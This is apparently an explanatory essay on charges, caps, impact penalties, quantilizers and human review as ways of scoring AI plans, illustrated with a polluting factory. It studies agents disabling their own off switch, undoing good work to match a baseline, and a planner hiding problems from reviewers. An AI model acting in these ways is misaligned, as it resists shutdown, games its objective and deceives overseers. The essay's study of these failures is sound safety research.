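The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* prove the general result for any number of activities and limits. Relaxing a limit slightly also lets the firm rearrange its plan, but this adds almost nothing, because the plan was already the best one at that price and small changes near a maximum barely affect the value. That leaves a gain of λ times the change in the limit. If a limit doesn't bind, as with a cap of 7 here, its shadow price is zero.

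### Charging for the damage instead

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou proposed a different charge, a tax equal to the harm an activity does to other people. Suppose each thousand tonnes does $6m of damage. Under a *Pigouvian charge* of $6m per thousand tonnes, the factory discharges 3 thousand tonnes. It earns $27m before the charge and does $18m of damage, for a net value of $9m. A cap of 4 thousand tonnes gives a net value of $8m, and no limit gives zero.

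The shadow price of 4 depends on the cap and on how profitable dumping is, not on the damage to the river. If cheaper treatment changed the profit curve to 10x − x², the shadow price of the same cap would fall from 4 to 2, though each tonne would do as much damage as before. The shadow price equals the damage per tonne only if the owner happens to set the cap at the best level, which is 3 in this example.

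Anyone who sees $4,000 a tonne in the program could easily mistake it for an estimate of the damage. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a tax below the harm done by one more unit leaves an unpriced externality. Here the charge falls short of that harm by $2,000 a tonne.

### When the charge misses the cap

The owner's profit curve is an estimate. If dumping is really worth 16x − x², a charge of 4 turns the score into 12x − x², which is highest at x = 6. A cap would have held the discharge at 4. To get the same result with a charge, the owner would have had to set it at 8, and calculating that requires knowing the true curve.

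The method fails when profit is a constant $5m per thousand tonnes, up to a capacity of 10. If the charge is below 5, the scorer chooses 10 because every unit still makes money. If the charge is above 5, it chooses 0. At exactly 5, all amounts have the same score and the result depends on how the program breaks ties, so no charge reliably gives 4.

A list of separate plans can have the same problem. Suppose a clean process earns $2m and discharges nothing, a middling one earns $3m and discharges 4 units, and a dirty one earns $6m and discharges 10. A cap of 4 selects the middling process. No charge can select it, because the charge would have to be below $0.25m a unit for the middling process to beat the clean one, and above $0.5m for it to beat the dirty one.

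Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that this can happen with smooth curves too, and show how hard it can be to find a working charge in practice. They trained a small classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. Of 20 fixed charges spanning six orders of magnitude, 14 left the average at 54% or lower and six pushed it to 75% or higher. They accept that a finer search might have found a charge that worked. They also object that a charge makes it easy to relax a requirement quietly, because lowering the charge looks like routine tuning, while raising a cap is plainly a decision to allow more harm.

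A charge that applies only above the cap avoids most of these difficulties. With a charge of 10 on each unit beyond 4, the scorer chooses exactly 4 for all three profit curves. The charge only has to exceed the shadow price, which is 4, 8 or 5 depending on the curve. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) trains language models with a similar rule, a fixed penalty that starts only when the average harm in a batch of answers passes a threshold. Because the threshold applies to the average, one very harmful answer can go unpenalized if the rest of the batch is harmless. A large enough profit can also outweigh the charge, but not a true cap.

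### Which mistake is safer

With perfect information, a charge and a cap can produce the same result. Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asked which one does better when somebody must set it before knowing the polluter's costs. In terms of the factory's discharge, his answer is

advantage of a charge = σ²(c − d) / 2c²

where σ² is the variance of the error in the estimated slope of profit, c is how fast that slope falls as discharge rises, and d is how fast the damage from one more unit rises. The charge is better if c is larger than d, and the cap is better if d is larger than c.

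Suppose the true profit is equally likely to be 8x − x² or 16x − x², and each thousand tonnes does $4m of damage however much the factory discharges. Then σ² is 16, c is 2 and d is 0, and the formula gives the charge a $4m advantage over the cap. If the profit turns out to be 16x − x², a charge of 4 leads to a discharge of 6 and a net value of $36m, against $32m under the cap. Exceeding the cap was better here because dumping had become more valuable and each tonne did no more harm than before.

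The comparison reverses when damage rises steeply past a threshold. Weitzman's example is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Suppose the river can absorb 5 thousand tonnes harmlessly, but any more uses up the oxygen and kills $40m worth of fish. If the true profit is 16x − x², the charge of 4 again leads to a discharge of 6. The factory earns $60m and the fish die, for a net value of $20m. The cap of 4 gives $48m, which is $7m less than the best possible result. Weitzman's formula is an approximation for smooth curves and modest errors, so it doesn't strictly apply to a sudden jump in damage like this one, but he reached the same conclusion about curves that bend sharply.

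Uncertainty about the damage doesn't appear in the formula. A poor estimate of what the river is worth makes a charge and a cap worse by the same amount, unless unexpected changes in damage and profit are correlated. Suppose a drought makes waste more expensive to treat and also leaves the river shallow. A charge then lets the factory discharge more when the river can absorb the least, which is a reason to prefer a cap.

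Charges do better when there are many polluters. Suppose one production line earns $(12x − x²)m from discharging x units of waste, another earns $(8y − y²)m from discharging y units, and their combined discharge must not exceed 4 units. A single charge of $6m per unit leads them to discharge 3 and 1, for a total profit of $34m before the charge. Separate caps of 2 each would give $32m. Tradable permits would also produce the better split, but *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed limits can beat tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes. Two factories on different rivers, for example, might trade until nearly all the waste went into one river.

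Weitzman also observed that companies almost never run their divisions by setting internal prices and letting each division maximize profit. He wrote that inside a firm, the price system "does not itself pass the market test." A scorer with built-in charges is an internal price system, so its designers shouldn't assume that prices are the natural choice.

### Charging the three plans

The three plans show what happens when a charge covers only some of the harm. The figures in the table are in millions of dollars and exclude fines.

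| Charges | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Chosen | True net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 | B | −3.0 |
| 6.0 on B | 2.0 | −3.0 | 2.3 | C | −5.7 |
| 1.1 on B, 0.4 on C | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | A | +2.0 |
| 6.0 on B, 8.0 on C | 2.0 | −3.0 | −5.7 | A | +2.0 |

Charging plan B for exactly the damage it does makes the scorer switch to the solvent, just as a large fine would, and the outcome is $2.7m worse. No charge on B alone can help, because a charge too small to cause the switch leaves B in first place. Economists call this a problem of the *second best*, where two things are wrong and correcting only one of them can make matters worse.

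Very rough charges on both plans are enough, however. Any charges above $1.0m on B and $0.3m on C select plan A, so the owner could underestimate the harm from B by 80% and from C by 95% and still get the right answer. For these plans, a complete list of harms matters much more than exact prices.

The owner might therefore put a default charge of, say, $0.5m on any chemical that nobody has studied. Together with the price on the river, that would be enough to stop plan C. But if plan A's new process also used an unstudied chemical, the default would lower both plans' scores equally and C would win again. A default charge works only if it lowers the scores of dangerous plans more than those of safe ones.

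Exact prices matter when profit and harm are both large and nearly equal. Suppose plan D earns $50m and does $55m of harm. The scorer prefers A to D only if the charge covers more than 87% of D's harm. The threshold is 17% for B and 4% for C. If the charge covers 85%, D scores $3.25m and wins, leaving the world $7m worse off than under A. Exact prices also matter when the system decides how much to do rather than which plan to follow. On the original profit curve, setting the charge $1m too low adds 500 tonnes of discharge.

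### Charges that adjust themselves

A program can find a shadow price by trial and error. It raises the charge when the discharge exceeds the cap and lowers it when the discharge is below it, for example by adding x − 4 to the charge each round and never letting the charge drop below zero. On the original curve, the charge goes from 0 to 2, 3 and 3.5, and the discharge from 6 to 5, 4.5 and 4.25. If the true profit then changes to 16x − x², the charge climbs toward 8 even if nobody knows the new curve. But the factory exceeds the cap while the charge is still rising, and if the river has a threshold at 5, the fish die in the first round.

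Ramirez and colleagues tested adjustable charges on their classifier, using 20 settings for how fast the charge moved. The average reached the 70% target with 15 of the settings, and the other five were too slow to reach it in time. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed charge that came closest.

When profit is a constant 5 per unit, the rule never settles. Starting from zero, the charge soon repeats the cycle 2, 8, 4, 10, 6, and the discharge repeats 10, 0, 10, 0, 0. The discharge averages exactly 4 but is never 4. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) explains how training a language model can go wrong in a similar way. Standard methods guarantee a good result only for the average of all the versions produced during training, but a company releases the last one.

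They damp the swings by making each update anticipate the next. They prove that the last version then approaches the best solution in an idealized setting and comes close to it with a real network, where how close depends on the errors in training. The limit still applies to an average over the model's answers. A factory could comply with that sort of limit by discharging 10 thousand tonnes four times out of ten and nothing otherwise.

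*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest existing method to a dollar scorer with a shadow price. In one version, a language model drafts several answers, a program scores each as helpfulness minus λ times harm, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. The researchers choose λ in advance using a small sample of prompts. The search is easy because average harm never rises as λ increases. Among the methods tested that don't retrain the model, this version best balanced helpfulness and harmlessness, and it came close to the methods that do retrain it.

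Chittepu and colleagues warn that the calibration may fail if real prompts differ from the sample, much as the charge of 4 failed when the profit curve changed. The guarantee also covers only average harm, as measured by a model trained on people's judgments of harmfulness. If those people overlooked a kind of harm, it would carry no charge, however carefully someone calibrated λ.

### Learned taxes for groups of agents

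When several AI systems affect one another, a central program can learn a separate tax for each. In *LOPT*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) train a "tax planner" that observes every agent's actions, taxes some agents' rewards and gives allowances to others. The planner learns by trial and error to maximize the agents' total reward.

One of their tests, a game called Cleanup, is a small version of the factory's river. Agents earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples stop growing if waste builds up in the water. Cleaning the water earns nothing, so selfish agents have a reason to leave it to others. With the learned taxes, five agents divided the work: one cleaned full time, two did both jobs, and two only picked apples. The pickers paid heavy taxes and the cleaner received a large allowance. The group collected more than under the other methods tested.

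The tax planner counts only rewards that belong to agents in the game. It taxes pollution in Cleanup because pollution leaves the agents with fewer apples. If the waste instead made people in a town downstream ill, and no agent lost a point, the planner would not learn to tax it. Learning the taxes means nobody has to set each price by hand, but somebody still has to decide whose losses count. The planner also can't learn to tax a harm until that harm has happened, so the method won't work for a disaster that can happen only once.

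### Bargaining over the river

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the people affected could settle the matter themselves. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (Lü, 2025) states the usual form of the theorem, which is that rational agents will reach an optimal distribution of resources on their own if property rights are well defined and bargaining costs nothing.

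Suppose the factory can choose only plan A or plan B. B earns it $1m more and does $6m of harm. If the people downstream own the river, the factory would have to pay them at least $6m for permission to dump, so it chooses A. If the factory has the right to dump, the people can pay it something between $1m and $6m to choose A. The river stays clean either way, although it matters a great deal to both sides who pays. (This ignores the gap between what people would pay to keep the river and what they would accept to lose it.)

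Adding plan C to the list causes trouble here too. If the contract forbids only dumping waste in the river, the factory can take the money and switch to the solvent.

Real bargainers also don't know exactly what each option is worth. Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, study an upstream and a downstream firm that must both learn this from experience. Without payments, the upstream firm learns what is best for itself, and the combined loss keeps growing in proportion to time. With payments, the downstream firm can test offers to find the smallest that gets the upstream firm to take each action. It then pays for whichever action leaves it best off, and the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes later work that extends the idea to changing environments.

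The proof assumes that the upstream firm responds to each offer by learning what pays best at the time. A more calculating firm could refuse fair offers to drive the price up. The simulation also ran for five million rounds, which would take a factory making one such decision a week about 96,000 years.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, let pairs of language models bargain in a board game where they often needed each other's chips to reach the goal. Without contracts, the models broke 32% of their promises to pay for a partner's move. When a program enforced contracts that the models had negotiated, their combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Contracts left in ordinary language could do harm. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 61% of games without contracts, 46% with ordinary-language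 contracts, and 79% with program-enforced contracts.

On boards where only one player needed help, the enforced contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. A factory that can dump waste without anyone's permission is in the stronger player's position, so it may have little reason to sign one. The game had only two players, and the six models were already old by late 2026.

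AI agents could make bargaining practical for the 100,000 people who would each lose $60 from plan B. But if they need to raise $1m to pay off the factory, each does better by letting the others contribute, however easy it is to negotiate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that harm one another by automating too much. Giving every worker an AI agent to bargain with the employer doesn't help, because the harm passes from firm to firm, and many firms would not keep to an agreement.

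Automated bargaining can also fail for trivial reasons. In an example from *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), a seller's agent offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent leaves after two, so they never agree, even if a deal would suit both. Such failures can spread through thousands of negotiations before a person notices.

Plan C has a more basic problem because people who don't know that a solvent is making them ill have no reason to bargain over it, and neither do their agents.

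## Penalty terms, fixed limits and human revision

A charge can only cover a harm that somebody has thought to list, and nobody had listed the harm from plan C. Some AI researchers have therefore tried to penalize large changes of any kind. The score becomes

S = dollars − λ × impact

where *impact* measures how far an action moves the world from a *baseline*, such as what would happen if the system did nothing, and λ is the amount subtracted for each unit of impact. Poisoning a town changes the world a great deal, so the penalty might count against such a plan even if nobody had heard of the poison.

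### Measuring change in general

A penalty that counted every difference from the baseline would treat a moved chair like a broken vase, but people mind the vase more, largely because the break can't be undone. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) therefore measure how much harder an action makes it to reach other states of the world. A state's reachability is 1 if the system is already in it and shrinks with every step needed to reach it, for example to 0.9 for one step and 0.81 for two. The program compares each state's reachability after the action with its reachability under the baseline, ignores any increases, and averages the drops over all states.

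Suppose a world has ten states, each two steps away under the baseline. An action puts one of them out of reach and moves a second to four steps away. Reachability drops by 0.81 for the first and 0.15 for the second, and averaging over all ten states gives an impact of about 0.10. A simpler measure, based only on whether the system can return to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred, so a system that had broken one would have no reason to avoid breaking the rest.

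*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures impact using goals instead of states, a method it calls *attainable utility preservation*. The designer gives the system a set of extra goals, which can be random. For each goal, the system estimates how well it could do after taking the action and after waiting instead. It adds up the sizes of the differences, counting gains and losses alike, and divides by the total for waiting. If three goals are worth 10, 20 and 30 after waiting and 8, 20 and 33 after the action, the impact is (2 + 0 + 3) ÷ 60, or about 0.08.

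The random goals can help because very different goals often depend on the same things. Broken equipment makes almost any product harder to make, so a system that stays able to pursue random goals will probably also stay able to do what its owner really wanted. In one of the tests, five random goals were enough.

### Early tests

Turner and colleagues used five small grid worlds, each with one mistake for the agent to avoid. The mistakes were irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner, walking into a person, disabling its own off switch, rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The table shows which versions of the penalty prevented each mistake.

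| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, compared with waiting one step | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, compared with the starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| The same, compared with never having acted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
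| The same, counting only losses of ability | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The agents in the table with attainable-utility penalties had perfect models of their worlds. A version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested a side-effect penalty in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned points for completing a task but none for leaving green patterns alone. On one task, an agent with a penalty based on a single extra goal did 39% as much damage to the green patterns as an unpenalized agent and earned 11% more reward. On another task, the penalty prevented only about a quarter of the damage. This is good evidence that a penalty can reduce damage nobody described to the agent, but the game is very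 different from a real setting such as a chemical factory.

### Choosing the baseline

The last four rows of the table show how much depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the system has a reason to prevent changes that people make. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent in a sushi restaurant that takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a hungry customer can't eat it. A factory system with this baseline might try to stop a supplier's owner from retiring.

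Comparing the outcome with a world in which the system never acted removes that problem but creates the one in the vase test. Without the agent, the vase would have fallen off the belt and broken. The agent earns its reward by rescuing the vase, then puts it back on the belt to bring the world closer to the baseline. Similarly, a system paid to clean up an old chemical spill could collect the money and then restore the spill.

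The version that passed every test compares each action with waiting at that moment. The rescue then counts once, when it happens, and undoing it brings no benefit. But the system must also look ahead, since a vase just placed on the belt is still whole. It therefore simulates what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing more, and what would happen if it did nothing at all.

When doing nothing would be disastrous, using it as the baseline hides the harm an action causes. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driving system did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee on the seats adds no damage compared with the baseline. Likewise, if a chemical reactor would explode with nobody controlling it, a small leak looks harmless next to the explosion. A baseline of ordinary careful operation would be better, but somebody has to define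 it for each machine.

Penalizing gains as well as losses discourages the agent from disabling its off switch, because preventing its own shutdown would let it keep abilities it would otherwise lose. But this approach also penalizes restoring a wetland, much as it penalizes draining one.

### Harms the measure misses

Plan C shows the limits of these measures. Attainable utility depends on what the system can still do, and the factory can still make bolts as well as before if its neighbours get cancer. A complete version of relative reachability would do better, because states in which those neighbours are healthy would become unreachable. But that version has to compare every pair of states, which is impossible outside toy worlds. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states and giving more weight to those people value. Somebody then has to choose the states and weights,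 and could easily leave out the neighbours' health.

Discounting delayed harms makes the problem worse. If effects count for 1% less with each week of delay, a permanent harm that starts after 20 years counts for about 0.003% of one that starts now. A system without the information that the solvent is toxic won't predict the illness.

### Choosing λ

Suppose the measure works as hoped and assigns an impact of 1 unit to plan A, 6 to plan B and 8 to plan C. Doing nothing has no impact and earns nothing. The table shows the scores in millions of dollars.

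| λ, in $m per unit | A | B | C | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 | B |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 | B |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −1.7 | A |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | −12.0 | −17.7 | Nothing |

Plan A earns $1m less than B but has 5 fewer units of impact, so it beats B once λ exceeds $0.2m per unit. It beats doing nothing as long as λ is below $2.0m, and the system chooses A between those values. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proves that, with penalties of this kind, doing nothing wins once λ reaches the highest ratio of gain to impact on the list. The upper limit is therefore A's ratio of $2.0m per unit, since the ratios for B and C are only $0.5m and about $0.29m. Agents in SafeLife also stopped moving when λ was large.

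Now suppose a boom in bolt prices multiplies every gain by ten while the impacts stay the same. A then wins only when λ is between $2m and $20m. At a λ of $0.5m, which worked well before, B scores $27.0m and A $19.5m. No single λ works in both cases, because the two ranges meet only at $2m, where the scores tie. Turner and colleagues prove the general rule for their method: if the rewards grow by some factor, λ must grow by the same factor to leave behaviour unchanged. A penalty set for small stakes therefore gives way when the stakes are large, which is when people would most want it to hold. (If the impacts also grew tenfold, as they might in a factory ten times the size, the original range would still work.)

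The designer could start with a very high λ and lower it until the system does something useful. With these three plans, the system would choose A first. But if the impact measure gave plan C only 0.5 units, C would have more profit and less impact than A, so no λ would make the system choose A. The system would choose C first as λ came down, and this would look like a success to the owner.

Overman and Bayati adjust λ automatically. After each action, someone reports whether it did harm, and the program adds η(ℓ − α) to λ. The term ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of harm the owner will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With α at 5%, one harmful action raises λ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it, so over time about one action in 20 does harm.

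One test of penalty terms used a text adventure game with labels for violations such as lying and stealing. Without a penalty, Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5%. With a penalty and a target rate of 10%, the rate was 10.9%, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49, a difference within the noise. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward was 39.5, not much above the 35 from always choosing the safest action. Another copy of Sonnet decided what counted as a violation, so the measurement could miss any violations that the model doesn't recognize.

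The guarantee is weak when decisions are infrequent. If doing nothing scores highest at a λ of 2, and the program starts λ at 0 with η at 0.1, the harm rate after n decisions can exceed the target by up to 21/n. After a year of weekly decisions, that is 40 percentage points. Starting λ at 2 lowers this limit to about 2 points, but the program then does nothing at first. Overman and Bayati also warn that the method suits frequent violations better than extremely rare catastrophes. It can't learn from plan C either, because nobody would report harm for years and λ would keep falling.

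Penalties can reduce good effects along with bad ones. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could do one another favours, some of which harmed a team that wasn't present. A penalty cut the rate of harm among these risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. That may be a good trade, depending on how much the lost favours were worth.

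### Limits that money can't outbid

A *fixed limit* removes a plan from the list before the scorer compares profits. If the rule forbids dumping waste in the river, plan B stays off the list whether it earns $3m or $30m. The limit therefore still excludes plan B when a boom in bolt prices would make it score highest despite the penalty.

Fixed limits work well when people know exactly what they want to rule out, but their rigidity makes them a poor way to prevent change in general. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid making an omelette, however large the reward, because broken eggs can't be made whole again.

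Fixed limits also need a probability threshold. In the United States, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven, so a 100-mile delivery has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. A rule against any plan that might kill somebody would stop a factory from shipping bolts. The rule has to forbid only plans whose chance of causing a death exceeds some number, and choosing that number involves some of the same judgments as choosing a price for a death.

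A limit on each plan's risk can also allow a large total risk. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000. A system that carries out 1,000 plans a year, each right at the limit, has almost a 10% chance of causing the harm that year. A planner could also split a forbidden plan with a risk of 1 in 2,000 into ten permitted ones at 1 in 20,000. A yearly budget for the total risk would fix both problems. Each plan then leaves less of the budget for the others, which gives risk a shadow price, but no amount of profit can increase the total.

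Someone must still name the harm, since a ban on dumping in the river doesn't cover the solvent. An alternative is to list what is allowed. Krakovna and colleagues describe a method by Shun Zhang and others in which the agent may change certain features of the world and must ask a supervisor about any others. Similarly, a factory could allow only tested chemicals. This rule would stop plan C, and also plan A if the new process used an untested chemical. It would reduce profit and take time, but its usual mistake would be to delay something harmless.

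Developers already put such limits on AI agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions Progent, which gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. A gate that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again cut this over-correction from 41.9% to 11.9%. A written rule that asked for evidence but blocked nothing cut it to 13.2%. A scorer that only forecasts dollars would still need the gate.

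### Choosing at random from the better plans

Penalties and limits both leave the actor taking the top-ranked plan. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a *quantilizer*, which instead picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of an ordinary mix of actions. The mix could be the actions human managers would take, weighted by how often they would take them. If q is 0.1, the quantilizer picks from the best tenth.

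This gives a simple guarantee. If managers would choose some plan 1% of the time, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 chooses it at most 10% of the time, since the plan can make up at most a tenth of the top tenth. The same holds for every plan, so

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the ordinary mix

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that no other method with an equally low guaranteed cost gets a better expected score.

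In the earlier example, one plan in 1,000 does $1bn of hidden damage and is also the most profitable, so taking the top plan from a list of 1,000 has an expected harm of about $630m. A plan drawn at random from the ordinary mix has an expected harm of only $1m, so a quantilizer with q at 0.1 keeps expected harm at about $10m however long the list is.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study nearly the same rule for language models. The model drafts many answers, a program scores them, and the user gets a random one from the top group. If the program always picked the best-scoring answer instead, drafting more answers would increasingly exploit errors in the scoring. They prove that this doesn't happen with the random pick. However, they judge answers by how often somebody would prefer them to a typical one. An answer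 that does $1bn of damage counts as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one, so Taylor's bound is more relevant to dollar harms.

A smaller q can lower the guaranteed net value. Suppose ordinary plans earn $1.0m on average with a standard deviation of $0.5m, normally distributed, and do $0.1m of hidden harm on average. Picking from all of them guarantees a net value of $0.9m. The top half earns $1.4m and does at most $0.2m of harm, so the guarantee rises to $1.2m. The top tenth earns $1.88m but might do $1.0m of harm, so the guarantee falls to $0.88m. *When to use quantilization* points out that if all plans earned the same, departing from ordinary behaviour would add risk without any gain.

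### What the bound assumes

A quantilizer works only if the ordinary mix of actions it draws from is already fairly safe. If most factories in the region dump their waste in the river, dumping is an ordinary action and the quantilizer will often choose it. The method limits rare disasters, but much of the harm that market prices leave out is routine, as it would be if Plan C's solvent were the industry standard.

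The bound also assumes that the hidden effects are only harms. Suppose 5% of ordinary plans each do $20m of hidden harm and another 5% each bring $20m of hidden benefit, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the harmful plans are the most profitable, a quantilizer with q at 0.05 picks only those, and expected harm is $20m. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the ordinary mix of plans has any guarantee.

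Repetition weakens the protection, as MIRI acknowledges in its summary. Suppose a market crash requires six unusual trades in a row, each of which a human trader would make 1% of the time. The chance of a human making all six is one in a trillion. A system that quantilizes each trade separately, with q at 0.1, could make each of them 10% of the time, which raises the chance to one in a million. Quantilizing whole sequences of trades would limit the increase to a factor of ten, but it would require knowing how often people carry out each sequence.

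Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated movement tasks and a pinball game where an agent could collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, the quantilizers beat an agent that maximized the flawed score. Compared with an agent that imitated people, they did clearly better on one movement task, with q at 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other and on pinball, the only task where the bound applied. The ordinary mix of actions had to be learned from a limited number of human examples, so the results reflect errors in that learning as well as the rule itself.

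*Embedded Agency* (2019) also warns that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until something fails, perhaps suddenly. A firm whose rivals earn more would be tempted to lower it. The paper adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build new agents that follow its rule. MIRI replies that handing control to a maximizer would be rare among the ordinary actions a quantilizer draws from, so it would rarely choose to. That reply is weaker now than in 2015, because buying software that maximizes profit has become an ordinary business decision.

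### Holding the rest still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who explained why attributes omitted from a proxy fall, also proved conditions under which two remedies work. One remedy is to hold every omitted attribute constant. If the proxy values the included attributes as people would with the rest fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility (Proposition 2).

Their content recommender shows a possible drawback of this remedy. It starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement quality, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being, and the squares can't add up to more than 100. Holding diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98, which leaves just enough for revenue and engagement to stay at 1. Utility can't fall below 16, but it also can't rise towards the 20 of the best state. The remedy also requires the system to avoid affecting a large and partly unknown set of attributes. Impact measures are meant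 to ensure this, but so far they do so only roughly.

### Letting people revise the score

The other remedy is for people to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either change the proxy or switch the system off. In the worst case this is useless, because a system that may do enormous damage for a tiny gain in the proxy could do it before the first check. The safest policy in that case is never to turn the system on (Proposition 3).

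Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* system, which reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for the proxy. They also assume that people put the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the proxy, where a little more of the resource does the most good. Under these assumptions, small increases in the proxy also increase utility (Theorem 3). If the system can't go beyond this safe range before the next check, every round increases utility (Proposition 4).

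In the recommender, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to start with, and maximizing them helps until all four attributes reach 5. If the system reaches that point in a week, a monthly review comes three weeks too late.

Combining the remedies reaches the best state (Proposition 5). In each round, people put the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy and hold the others constant. The first round could trade diversity for revenue until both are 5, which raises utility from 16 to 18. The second could trade well-being for engagement in the same way, which raises utility to 20. But this method needs measures of diversity and well-being, which the designers left out of the original proxy because they are hard to measure.

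Human revision of the score works only under demanding conditions. People must see the whole state of the world, not just the proxy, and know what matters most to them. The world must change slowly compared with the time between reviews. The harm must be small or reversible, because revising the score can't undo the poisoning of a town. The system must also leave the off switch and the review process alone, but scoring in dollars gives it no reason to. For example, if a review has a 10% chance of stopping a plan that would earn $3m, a report that hides the problem is worth an expected $0.3m, so a planner could propose one.

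### What the reviewer needs to see

Many companies would address these problems by having a person approve each plan. If that person sees only the scores, $3.0m, $2.3m and $2.0m, approval adds almost nothing. The reviewer might reject an absurd figure, such as $300m for a small factory. But the figures show only that B earns more than A, so the reviewer would approve the plan the actor would have chosen anyway.

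The scorer could instead use separate columns to report the effects it can't price, each in its own units. The entries below are invented, like the plans.

| Plan | Gain to the firm | Waste put in the river | Neighbours exposed | Toxicity | Can the factory undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.0m | None | None | Not applicable | Yes |
| B | $3.0m | 1,000 tonnes | 100,000 | Known to kill fish | Partly, over years |
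| C | $2.3m | None | 100,000 | Nobody has tested it | Unknown |

The reviewer can now see that B's extra $1m over A comes with 1,000 tonnes of waste, and can reject it without saying what a river is worth. C's row lists no proven harm, but it shows that 100,000 people would breathe an untested substance for the sake of $0.3m. A blank or a zero under toxicity would have hidden that, so the report has to distinguish "none" from "unknown". It should also include the second- and third-ranked plans, because a reviewer who saw only B wouldn't know that A offers two thirds of the money without the damage.

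Overman and Bayati's system already produces something similar. Five small models separately rate each action for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust, and a program then adds up how far the ratings differ from those of the safest action. Showing a reviewer the five ratings before the program combines them would take almost no extra work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* offers some evidence that specific information helps, though its reviewers were the agents themselves. An automatic check identified for them the code that had made downstream tests fail, and the results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep doing favours in safer ways.

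Separate columns also have weaknesses. A harm that nobody imagined gets no column. The estimates can lean toward profit, and adding safety to a profit objective made no clear difference in So's experiment. The estimates should therefore come from a model that never sees the objective. Reviewers also get tired, and they would soon approve an hourly list of plans with 20 columns as automatically as they would a single number. The factory could send a person only the plans with an "unknown" or an effect that nobody can undo. That person would review B and C, and the machine would handle A.
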